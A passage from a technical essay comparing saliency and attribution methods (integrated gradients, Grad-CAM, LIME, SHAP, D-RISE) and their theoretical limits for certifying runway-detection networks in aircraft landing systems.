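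They need one because software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. With 20 steps, each cue in the two-cue example scores only 0.45 if the software counts the gradient as zero at the point where the function flattens. The scores then add up to 0.9 instead of 1, and the remedy is to use more steps.

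The scores from integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. An image of random noise would also qualify, they note, though black may show edges more cleanly. However, the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so against a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, however much it affects the network's output. This is a problem for night approaches, where much of the image is dark, and it favours white threshold markings over dark asphalt.

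A baseline can also remove too little. Suppose an engineer uses a blurred image as the baseline, and it leaves each cue at half strength. The toy network's output is 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and stays at 1 along the path to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives both cues a score of 0.

### Grad-CAM and the size of its cells

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually took the last such layer, where the patterns are most meaningful but the grid still preserves their positions. The method first gives each feature map *Aᵏ* a weight, the average gradient of the output over the map's *Z* cells:

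*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*f*/∂*Aᵏᵢⱼ*

It then adds the maps together with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ *αₖAᵏ*)

Because the weight is an average over the whole map, it does not preserve where the output was sensitive to the pattern. If a feature map responds to straight edges, and the output depends only on the edges near the runway, the heatmap can still highlight a road elsewhere in the image. Grad-CAM also uses gradients only at the actual input. If later layers saturate there, as the two-cue function does, the weights are zero and the heatmap is blank.

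The heatmap has only as many cells as each feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues report a 14 by 14 grid for the last convolutional layer of VGG, a well-known image classifier. Many later networks halve the image's resolution five times, which reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid with cells 32 pixels wide. Valentin and colleagues report that a distant runway is less than ten pixels wide, so a single cell over three times that width covers the runway, the grass on both sides and perhaps a parallel taxiway, all of which get the same score.

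Each cell stays 32 pixels across even if the image is larger. A LARD 2.0 image 1,024 pixels wide would give a 32 by 32 grid in the same network. With that dataset's camera settings, a 45-metre runway is narrower than one cell until the aircraft is about 1,250 metres away. Shrinking the image to 224 pixels first would reduce the runway to about one and a half pixels wide at 6,000 metres. Valentin and colleagues are concerned with errors of two pixels, a sixteenth of a cell's width.

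This coarseness is hard to see in the finished picture because software usually enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and smooths the transitions between cells. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps became much worse at distinguishing classes as they moved to earlier layers. They also offer Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a guided-backpropagation map. The fine detail in the result comes from guided backpropagation and has that method's weaknesses.

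Cropping helps more. The Daedalean system's second network receives a 128-pixel crop in which the runway's box is about 43 pixels wide at any distance. A network that reduced this crop by a factor of 32 would still have only a 4 by 4 grid, with the runway covering one or two cells in each direction.

### LIME on superpixels

LIME imitates the network near one input with a simple model, then reads the scores from that model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to work for any classifier or regressor, using only inputs and outputs. For images, it first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It makes many copies of the picture, greys out a random set of superpixels in each, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear function *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + Σ *wᵢzᵢ*, where *zᵢ* is 1 if superpixel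 *i* is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², with *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²)

where *D* is the distance between the altered copy and the original. Copies closer to the original count for more, and the width *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls off. To keep the explanation readable, LIME allows only *K* superpixels to have non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten in their example with an image classifier called Inception, and explaining one of its predictions took about ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

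The analyst thus chooses the superpixels, the filling, the number of samples, *σ* and *K*. The superpixels limit how detailed the explanation can be, because LIME cannot separate two things in the same superpixel. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* gives LIME's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. On a 224-pixel image, 50 superpixels average about 1,000 pixels each, which is about the area of a 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell. Unlike those cells, superpixels follow visible boundaries, so one might fit a runway closely, but a faint runway in haze could share a superpixel with the surrounding grass. The default segmentation algorithm is Quick-Shift, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). Researchers still study this choice, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares segmentation strategies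 for scanned pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that showing and hiding superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image. The same limitation applies to the styles of landing images that worry Valentin and colleagues.

The two-cue network has four possible masked versions. The output is 0 with both cues hidden and 1 in the other three cases. If all four count equally, the best-fitting line is

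*g* = 0.25 + 0.5*m* + 0.5*e*

so each cue scores 0.5. At the input itself, the line predicts 1.25, although the true output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result, which would reveal errors like this.

LIME's usual weighting changes the scores. Suppose each hidden cue multiplies a sample's weight by *r*. The slope for each cue is then *r*/(1 + *r*), which is 0.5 when *r* = 1, about 0.33 when *r* = 0.5, and about 0.09 when *r* = 0.1. As the analyst narrows the neighbourhood, LIME's scores move from those of integrated gradients towards those of the plain gradient.

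### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the parts of an image one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output when it appears. The Shapley value of a part is its average contribution over every possible order. For *M* parts, the formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

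where *S* runs over every set of parts that excludes *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the parts in *S* are visible.

The example has two orders. If the marking appears first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the edge adds nothing. If the edge appears first, it gets the whole increase. Averaged over both orders, the marking and the edge each get 0.5.

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of visible parts. That is only 32 combinations for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but about 10¹⁵ for an image with 50 superpixels. KernelSHAP, the approximation by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, runs the network on a sample of the combinations and fits a linear function, much as LIME does. It replaces LIME's distance weighting with

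*π*(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)]

where *s* is the number of visible parts and C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose them. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with this weighting and every combination included, the fit gives the exact Shapley values. With ten superpixels, a combination that shows one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of a combination that shows five. Combinations that show none or all have infinite weight, which forces the fitted line to match the network at the baseline and at the input. The equally weighted LIME fit missed by 0.25 at both of those points in the two-cue example.

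The analyst still has to choose the superpixels, the number of samples and how to represent hidden parts. Lundberg and Lee define *f*(*S*) as the network's average output over inputs that share the visible parts. This average is hard to calculate for photographs, so analysts often draw the hidden parts from unrelated images or replace them with a fixed value, as LIME does.

These substitutes can change the result substantially. Suppose a network uses only the marking, so *f* = *m*, and that the marking and edge are either both present or both absent, equally often. The edge alone is then enough to predict an output of 1. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, the average output before anything is revealed is 0.5, and each cue gets half of the remaining 0.5. The edge scores 0.25 even though the network ignores it. If the analyst instead replaces the hidden cue with zero, the edge correctly scores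 0. An engineer looking for shortcuts should generally prefer the second method, because the first could give credit to a hillside that always appears beside the runway, even if the network ignores it.

### Why the answers differ

A network's output is one number, while a heatmap can contain thousands of scores. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, infinitely many sets of scores are compatible with the same output, so each method has to add its own assumptions. In the two-cue example, the methods' scores measure different things because their assumptions differ.

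| Method | Score for each cue | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Would the output change if this cue became slightly stronger or weaker? |
| Occlusion, one cue at a time | 0 | Would the output change if this cue alone disappeared? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | How much of the rise in output comes from this cue as the whole image fades in? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | How much does this cue add on average, over every order of revealing the cues? |
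| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | How steeply does the best-fitting line rise with this cue? |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 or 1 | None that depends only on the network's outputs |

All the scores in the first five rows are correct. An engineer who wants to know whether the guidance would still work with a worn threshold marking needs the occlusion score, and a score of 0 suggests that it would. But that 0 is misleading if the engineer wants to know whether the network uses the marking at all.

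Occlusion would be even more misleading if the second cue were a hillside instead of the runway edge. The hillside would score 0 as long as the marking was visible, but the network would rely on the hillside whenever snow covered the marking. Methods that start from a baseline would give the hillside a score of 0.5 and reveal the shortcut.

Shapley values and LIME can also give the same scores to networks that combine cues differently. Suppose a second network computes min(*m*, *e*), so it needs both cues. The Shapley values at (1, 1) are again 0.5 each, and so are the slopes of the equally weighted LIME fit. Occlusion distinguishes the two networks, scoring each cue 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The difference matters for safety because only the first network tolerates losing a cue. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between inputs or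 the logic a network uses to combine them.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values also differ when the inputs are unequal. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. They calculate that integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because it is the smaller input throughout the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues think preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

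An applicant who submits heatmaps should therefore state the question before choosing the method. Averaging the scores from several methods would not help, since the average of 0 and 0.5 is not the answer to either question.

### Explaining a detected box

All these methods explain a single number, which for a classifier is normally the score of one class. A runway or traffic detector has no such obvious choice because it proposes many overlapping boxes, each with four coordinates, a set of class probabilities and often an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object). Later steps discard weak proposals and duplicates. If an analyst covers part of the image, the original box may move, receive a lower score or disappear, and a different proposal may take its place.

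In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) solve this with a method called D-RISE. The analyst specifies a target box and class. D-RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times, runs the detector each time, and compares every proposal *j* with the target *t*:

*s*(*t*, *j*) = IoU(*t*, *j*) × cos(*Pₜ*, *Pⱼ*) × *Oⱼ*

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second term measures how similar their class probabilities are, and *Oⱼ* is the proposal's objectness. D-RISE weights each mask by the highest *s* for that masked image. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks, so a region scores highly if the detector tends to find the target when that region is visible.

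The target can also be an object that the detector missed. For example, an engineer can enter the position of a missed runway and see which parts of the image favour detecting it. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods can't do this because there is no output to start from. They also got poor maps when they applied gradients and Grad-CAM to the class probability of a detected box.

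D-RISE scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Suppose the masks hide each cue of the two-cue network independently, half the time. The average output is 1 when the marking is visible and 0.75 when an irrelevant patch of sky is visible, so a high score by itself does not show that the detector used a region. Random masks may also leave some pixels visible more often than others. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) corrects for this by dividing each pixel's total by its coverage.

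A D-RISE map is much more sensitive to small movements of the box when the runway is distant. Moving a box seven pixels wide sideways by one pixel reduces its IoU with the original to 6/8, or 0.75, while the same shift leaves the IoU of a box 140 pixels wide at about 0.99. Because the formula multiplies its terms, the score also doesn't show which one changed. A well-placed box with low confidence (IoU 0.9, objectness 0.5) gets the same score as a confident box in the wrong place (IoU 0.5, objectness 0.9).

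If "runway" is the detector's only class, the cosine term is always 1, because it compares only the directions of two lists of class probabilities, and all lists with a single positive entry have the same direction. *BSED* (2023), which estimates Shapley values for detectors, uses the target class's score instead of the cosine, so its result would still reflect a loss of class confidence. Some detectors don't report every term the score uses. *On the black-box explainability of object detection models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the score for YOLOv8, a widely used detector, to rely on box position and objectness. It also compares ways of making the masks, including random grids and superpixels at several scales.

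Petsiuk and colleagues typically used 5,000 masks built from a 16 by 16 grid, with each cell visible half the time. A finer 30 by 30 grid made the maps more speckled, and they note that higher mask resolution requires more masks. Processing one image on a single graphics processor took about 70 seconds with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. At 70 seconds per image, the 300,000 images needed to bound bad cases at 1 in 100,000 would take about 243 days.

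Other methods can use the same kind of similarity score. *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) combined such a score with KernelSHAP on superpixels. For Grad-CAM, Hogan made separate maps for the three detection layers of YOLOv5, so this approach requires choosing a layer as well as an output.

### Explaining a corner coordinate

A keypoint regressor returns numbers directly, so an analyst can explain one of them, such as the horizontal coordinate of the runway's near left corner. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM can explain any differentiable output, but its final step sets negative totals to zero. This makes sense for a class, where a positive total is evidence in favour. For a coordinate measured from the left side of the image, positive only means further right, so the heatmap would show what pushes the estimate to the right and hide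 what pushes it to the left. If the coordinate were measured from the right side instead, the heatmap would show only what pushes the estimate to the left, even though the network's estimate of the corner's position would be the same. An analyst can avoid this by keeping both positive and negative totals.

Baselines are also harder to choose for regressors than for classifiers. A good classifier gives a black image a runway score near zero because the image contains no runway, but a regressor still outputs a position for the runway corner. Suppose it outputs 512 pixels for the black image and 520 for the real one. Integrated gradients then divides the 8-pixel difference among the input pixels. If the output for the real image were also 512, the scores would add up to zero, however heavily the network relied on the runway.

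The most useful number to explain may be one computed from the network's outputs. For example, the runway's apparent width, the difference between the horizontal coordinates of its left and right corners, is a cue to distance. For signed gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the map for width equals the difference between the two corners' maps, provided the baseline and other settings are the same. A region that shifts both corners equally would be bright in each corner's map but absent from the width map. An engineer would want the width map to investigate distance errors and a map for the corners' average position to investigate sideways errors.

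Occlusion can cover all the coordinates at once if the analyst records how far the whole estimate moves, but the map then doesn't show in which direction it moves. The analyst could also pass the corners through the geometric calculation and explain the aircraft's position in metres.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and share information between them through attention, which computes how much each patch draws on every other. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP work on transformers unchanged because these methods need only the model's outputs, and integrated gradients works because transformers are differentiable. Analysts can also apply Grad-CAM by arranging the patches back into a grid. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid, and each cell is still wider than a distant runway in the image. Guided backpropagation is harder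 to apply because most transformers use smoother functions in place of ReLUs.

Other methods use the attention values themselves. Attention rollout multiplies the values from successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final result. Later methods combine attention with gradients or pass relevance scores back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues warned, writing about an older type of language network, that attention is only one route by which an input can affect an output. The same is true of transformers, which also carry information forward through connections that bypass attention. Attention rollout has another drawback for landing networks, because its scores do not depend on which output the analyst wants to explain. If one transformer estimates all four runway corners from a shared final representation, rollout gives the same map for each corner.

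## What mathematics says attributions can show

Many sets of scores fit the same output, so some researchers start with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable scores should have, and look for a method that satisfies them. An applicant could cite these axioms to a regulator to justify the method. Mathematicians can also use the same axioms to prove that the scores cannot answer some questions about a network.

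### What the axioms guarantee

| Axiom | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline |
| Sensitivity | If the image and the baseline differ in one input only, and their outputs differ, that input has a non-zero score |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output scores zero |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of networks are the same weighted sum of each network's scores |
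| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that always give the same outputs get the same scores |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity is useful for ensembles. If a landing system averages the outputs of four networks, engineers can average the four heatmaps to get the system's heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues note that completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one input differs from the baseline, that input must account for the whole change in output. Guided backpropagation fails implementation invariance, since it produced different scores for two versions of the same two-cue network.

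Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a team's winnings satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Both methods can be unique because their axioms differ in detail. This also explains why they divided the credit differently when the output was the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Neither input raises the output without the other, so Shapley's symmetry axiom requires them to get equal credit. The symmetry axiom for integrated gradients applies only to inputs with equal values, so it allows an unequal split here. Both methods satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity, so we can't use those axioms to decide which answer is right.

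*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. So if two methods that share those axioms highlight the same part of an image, their agreement may reflect the axioms more than the network. Wang and colleagues also caution that an explanation that satisfies the axioms may still not be useful. None of the axioms in the table requires a score to predict how changing part of the image would change the output.

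### Opposite behaviours with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores from complete and linear methods, which include integrated gradients and the common version of SHAP, can fail to predict how a network's output responds to a change in its input. In their setting, a user chooses between two descriptions of the network's behaviour near an input by applying some rule to the attribution scores alone. For example, the user might want to know whether the estimated position of a runway corner moves or stays put when the threshold marking fades slightly.

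The quality of a rule depends on how often it detects real movement and how often it raises a false alarm. The theorem concerns a rule's performance over all the networks that the user considers possible:

guaranteed detection rate ≤ worst-case false-alarm rate

A coin flip achieves equality, with both rates at one half. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

The proof makes two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a black image normally does. The class of possible networks must also include ones that combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line segments further away.

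A network with a single input is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose the input is the brightness of the threshold marking, from 0 to 1, and the output is the horizontal position of a runway corner in pixels. The actual brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then allows only one score, the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Here are four possible networks, whose outputs follow straight lines between the values shown:

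| Network | Output at 0 (baseline) | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 (actual) | Output at 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 504 | 504 | 504 | 4 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 504 | 508 | 4 |
| C | 504 | 504 | 504 | 504 | 0 |
| D | 504 | 500 | 504 | 508 | 0 |

Networks A and B have the same score, but a slight fading of the paint moves only B's estimate. C and D both score zero, but the same fading moves only D's estimate. A certifier who took D's zero to mean that the marking doesn't matter would be wrong, because fading from 0.8 to 0.7 moves D's estimate of the corner by four pixels, twice the error that concerns Valentin and colleagues. B and D behave identically around the actual image but have different scores.

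The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the function's behaviour near the input, then change the function farther from it until its value at the baseline gives whatever score they want. Linearity lets them do this for one input of a larger network without changing the scores of the others. They also extend the result to groups of inputs, so it covers regions of an image as well as single pixels.

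The certifier wants to know whether the output would change if a region changed, for example through worn paint, a shadow or a wet patch. Whether the output would change if the region took its baseline value is a different question. In the one-input example, the score is enough to answer this second question exactly. With several interacting regions it may not be, since Shapley values gave the marking 0.5 both in the network that needed it and in the network that did not.

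Such failures can occur without specially built functions. Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of simple one-input polynomials with a randomly chosen coefficient and found that, under their conditions on the baseline, the score and the slope had opposite signs at least a quarter of the time.

### Whether the theorem applies to a runway network

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and Bilodeau and colleagues argue that such networks meet their richness assumption if they are of reasonable size. A landing network with over two million weights seems likely to qualify. However, the theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of networks, while a certifier has one network with a fixed architecture, trained on real approaches, and such training might never produce anything like network D.

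Good test results would not rule it out, though. The proof relies on the network's behavior at the baseline and on images between the baseline and the input, and no test set of real approaches contains black or half-faded images. If the analyst uses real approach images as the baseline for SHAP, accurate outputs on those images do constrain the sum of the scores, but not how SHAP divides it among regions, because that depends on the network's response to composites of different images.

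Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). They changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted which way the output would change, or whether the change would be unusually large. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method they tried was about as accurate as guessing.

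These results are some evidence that the theorem matters in practice, but they concern single pixels in small images. A runway threshold marking seen from close range covers hundreds of pixels, and a method that fails on each pixel could still rank whole regions usefully.

Plain gradients, LIME, Grad-CAM and occlusion fall outside the theorem because they are not both complete and linear, but this does not make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient correctly detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. In the example, the gradient is zero for A and C and 40 pixels per unit of brightness for B and D. But worn paint is a larger change, and a network's output could be flat at a brightness of 0.8 and still jump at 0.6.

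Their alternative is to change the input and run the network again. If the tester knows a limit on how fast the output can change, random sampling can reach any desired detection rate without false alarms. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the tester wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in an input can move the output by more than 1 per cent. For one pixel, their formula gives a detection rate of 1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵, or 92 per cent, after five runs. Ten pixels that vary independently need roughly 20,000 runs for a rate just over 90 per cent. At the speed Petsiuk and colleagues reported for YOLOv3, these take less than five minutes, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Testing a specific change takes far fewer runs. For example, an engineer can draw the runway threshold at five levels of wear and run the network once on each.

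### What background knowledge adds

Günther, Szabados and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They start with all the functions that a user considers possible and discard those that disagree with the model's output for one input. Then they discard those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step narrows down the model's possible behaviour on other inputs.

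Without further assumptions, attributions are often uninformative about the model they explain. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Günther and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of explanations, so putting 300 heatmaps in a certification file would not by itself solve the problem. They prove their results for tabular data and leave the consequences for images to later work.

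Explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple or smooth. For gradients, the reason is ordinary calculus. If the slope of a corner estimate can change by at most *K* per unit of brightness, a change of size *d* moves the estimate by at most

|slope| × *d* + *K* × *d*²/2

If the slope is zero and changes at a rate of at most *K* = 400, a brightness change of 0.1 moves the corner by at most two pixels. An applicant who could prove that limit on the rate could use the gradient to bound the corner's movement. A ReLU network has no finite *K* because its slope jumps where its linear pieces meet, so the applicant would need a different kind of limit, perhaps from formal verification.

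*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with features that carry overlapping information, as runway edges and threshold markings do. Two equally accurate networks may rely on these features to different degrees, one more on the edges and the other more on the markings. A faithful ranking must then put the edges first for one network and the markings first for the other, so it cannot stay the same when engineers retrain. A ranking that stays the same must either misrepresent one network or leave the two features unranked. The proof is four lines long and has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

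Certification needs only part of what this theorem rules out. The weights stay fixed after approval, so a heatmap has to be faithful to the approved network but need not match another network's heatmap. However, engineers cannot assume that a ranking also holds for a retrained version or another member of an ensemble, even if the networks are equally accurate.

### An irrelevant input with the highest Shapley score

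*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantee the output when held at their current values, and irrelevant otherwise. A set is minimal if removing any input from it would lose the guarantee.

One of their examples has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 only if *x*₁ is 0 and exactly one of *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ is 1. This could represent an alert that sounds when exactly one of three cameras (*x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄) reports a runway, unless the crew inhibits it by setting *x*₁ to 1. All four inputs are currently 0, so the crew has not inhibited the alert, no camera reports a runway, and the alert is silent.

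The three camera reports guarantee silence whatever the position of the switch, and no two of them are enough. The cameras are therefore relevant and the switch is irrelevant. To calculate the Shapley value of the switch, Marques-Silva and Huang average the output over all combinations of the inputs not yet revealed:

| Cameras revealed before the switch | Number of such sets | Average output before | Average output after | Weight of each set | Contribution to score |
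|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.047 |
| One | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.063 |
| Two | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.063 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.172** |

Each camera scores −0.120, so the irrelevant switch has the largest absolute score. The calculation violates no axiom. The switch is not a dummy, because it would matter if one camera detected a runway. The four scores also add up to −3/16, as completeness requires. Shapley values give the switch credit for its effect in situations where the cameras report something else.

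Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four inputs. For some input values, an irrelevant input had the single largest score in 1.9 per cent of the functions and outranked at least one relevant input in 62 per cent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows the same problem in models that output continuous numbers, including models with a limit on how fast the output can change. This matters for landing networks, which output coordinates.

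*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that the examples are contrived with two decision trees from earlier publications, one for diagnosing meningitis. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7 per cent of possible inputs in one tree and 16.8 per cent in the other. Critics also suggested using a baseline instead of an average over all inputs, but the paper reports that initial experiments with baselines gave even worse results. The alert example is consistent with this. With a baseline in which the crew has inhibited the alert and all three cameras see a runway, the switch scores 0.25 and each camera −0.083.

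A more serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different kinds of importance, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. The paper replies that no sensible meaning of importance could give the top score to an input that plays no part in the prediction. That claim is too strong, since the switch clearly matters to the alert in general. But the objection doesn't help an applicant much, because if a Shapley score measures importance averaged over other situations, a certifier cannot use it to find out what determined the output in the situation being explained.

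Létoffé and colleagues themselves attribute the fault to what SHAP averages, not to Shapley's formula, and *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024) proposes averaging something else. One could, for example, give a set of inputs the value 1 if it guarantees the current output and 0 otherwise. In the alert example, the switch would then score 0 and each camera one third. This is difficult because establishing a guarantee requires a proof that covers every possible value of the remaining inputs.

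Strict relevance suits ACAS Xu well because the system has few inputs and a fixed list of advisories. In some encounters, the network might advise a strong left turn whatever the other aircraft's speed, yet SHAP could still rank that speed highest. The definition is less useful for a landing network that estimates corner positions from images. Almost any pixel can shift an estimate slightly, so nearly every pixel is relevant if the output must stay exactly the same. Engineers would have to allow a tolerance in the estimate, such as two pixels, to usefully separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones.

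### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to post-hoc explanation altogether. Rudin argues that an explanation agreeing with the model on every input would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand directly.

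LIME's fit to the two-cue network is a small example, because the line predicts 1.25 where the network outputs 1. A heatmap does not predict an output, so it becomes wrong only when someone uses it to infer what the network would do. The argument also does not establish how common the errors are or where they occur. An approximation that fails in fog may be accurate enough in clear daylight, if the applicant can show where the boundary lies. As for the alternative, the Daedalean system already calculates the aircraft's pose with ordinary geometry, but it still needs a learned network to find the runway's outline in the pixels.

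Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that an approximate explanation may still help engineers find faults. Günther and colleagues, despite their negative results, accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem in debugging. Engineers can check a suspicion directly. If a heatmap highlights a hillside, an engineer can paint the hillside out, run the network again and see whether the predicted runway corners move, so a misleading map wastes little time. But if the map highlights only the runway, the engineer has no specific feature to test, and would have to alter the rest of the scene piece by piece to learn whether the network depends on any of it.

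## Randomisation tests of attribution methods

A heatmap that highlights the runway is poor evidence if the same method would produce much the same map for a network that has learned nothing. Engineers can check this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and generating the map again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on several popular methods, and two failed. CoDANN II cites results of this kind in its warning about saliency maps.

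### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in a cascade, starting at the output and working back towards the image until no trained weights remained. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network could only memorise, so it reached over 95 per cent accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map cannot show how the properly trained network connects images with their labels.

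The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, which was randomised in 17 stages. The experiments also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label test used only these small networks.

They compared maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the scores. For the photographs, they added two measures of visual resemblance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and the other measure correlates the maps' edge directions. As a calibration, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

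Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, with maps that hardly changed as the weights were randomised. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear on SSIM, which on Inception v3 stayed as high as for the two methods that failed, possibly because coarse, smooth maps tend to resemble one another.

For integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more stages. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so features of the image can appear in the map even when the gradients are noise. With a black baseline, bright runway threshold markings could therefore stand out on the map of an untrained landing network.

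Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray and, like a landing network, outputs a number. They drew guided-backpropagation maps with trained weights and with entirely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. The maps from guided backpropagation looked strikingly similar to that output. On an approach image, an edge detector would mark the sides of the runway, the threshold and the horizon, which are the cues an engineer hopes to see in an attribution map.

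The 2018 results overstated the failure of guided backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the method's maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, randomising the last layers still hardly changes the maps, although a landing network uses those layers to turn what it has detected into coordinates.

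### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. The backward pass builds the map by adding up filters at each position, and each filter counts in proportion to the weight that connects it to the output. The ordinary ReLU rule keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch of image *y* at that position. If the filter weights *w* are random with standard deviation *c*, the average contribution is

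E[*w* × 1(*w*·*y* > 0)] = (*c*/√(2π)) × *y*/‖*y*‖

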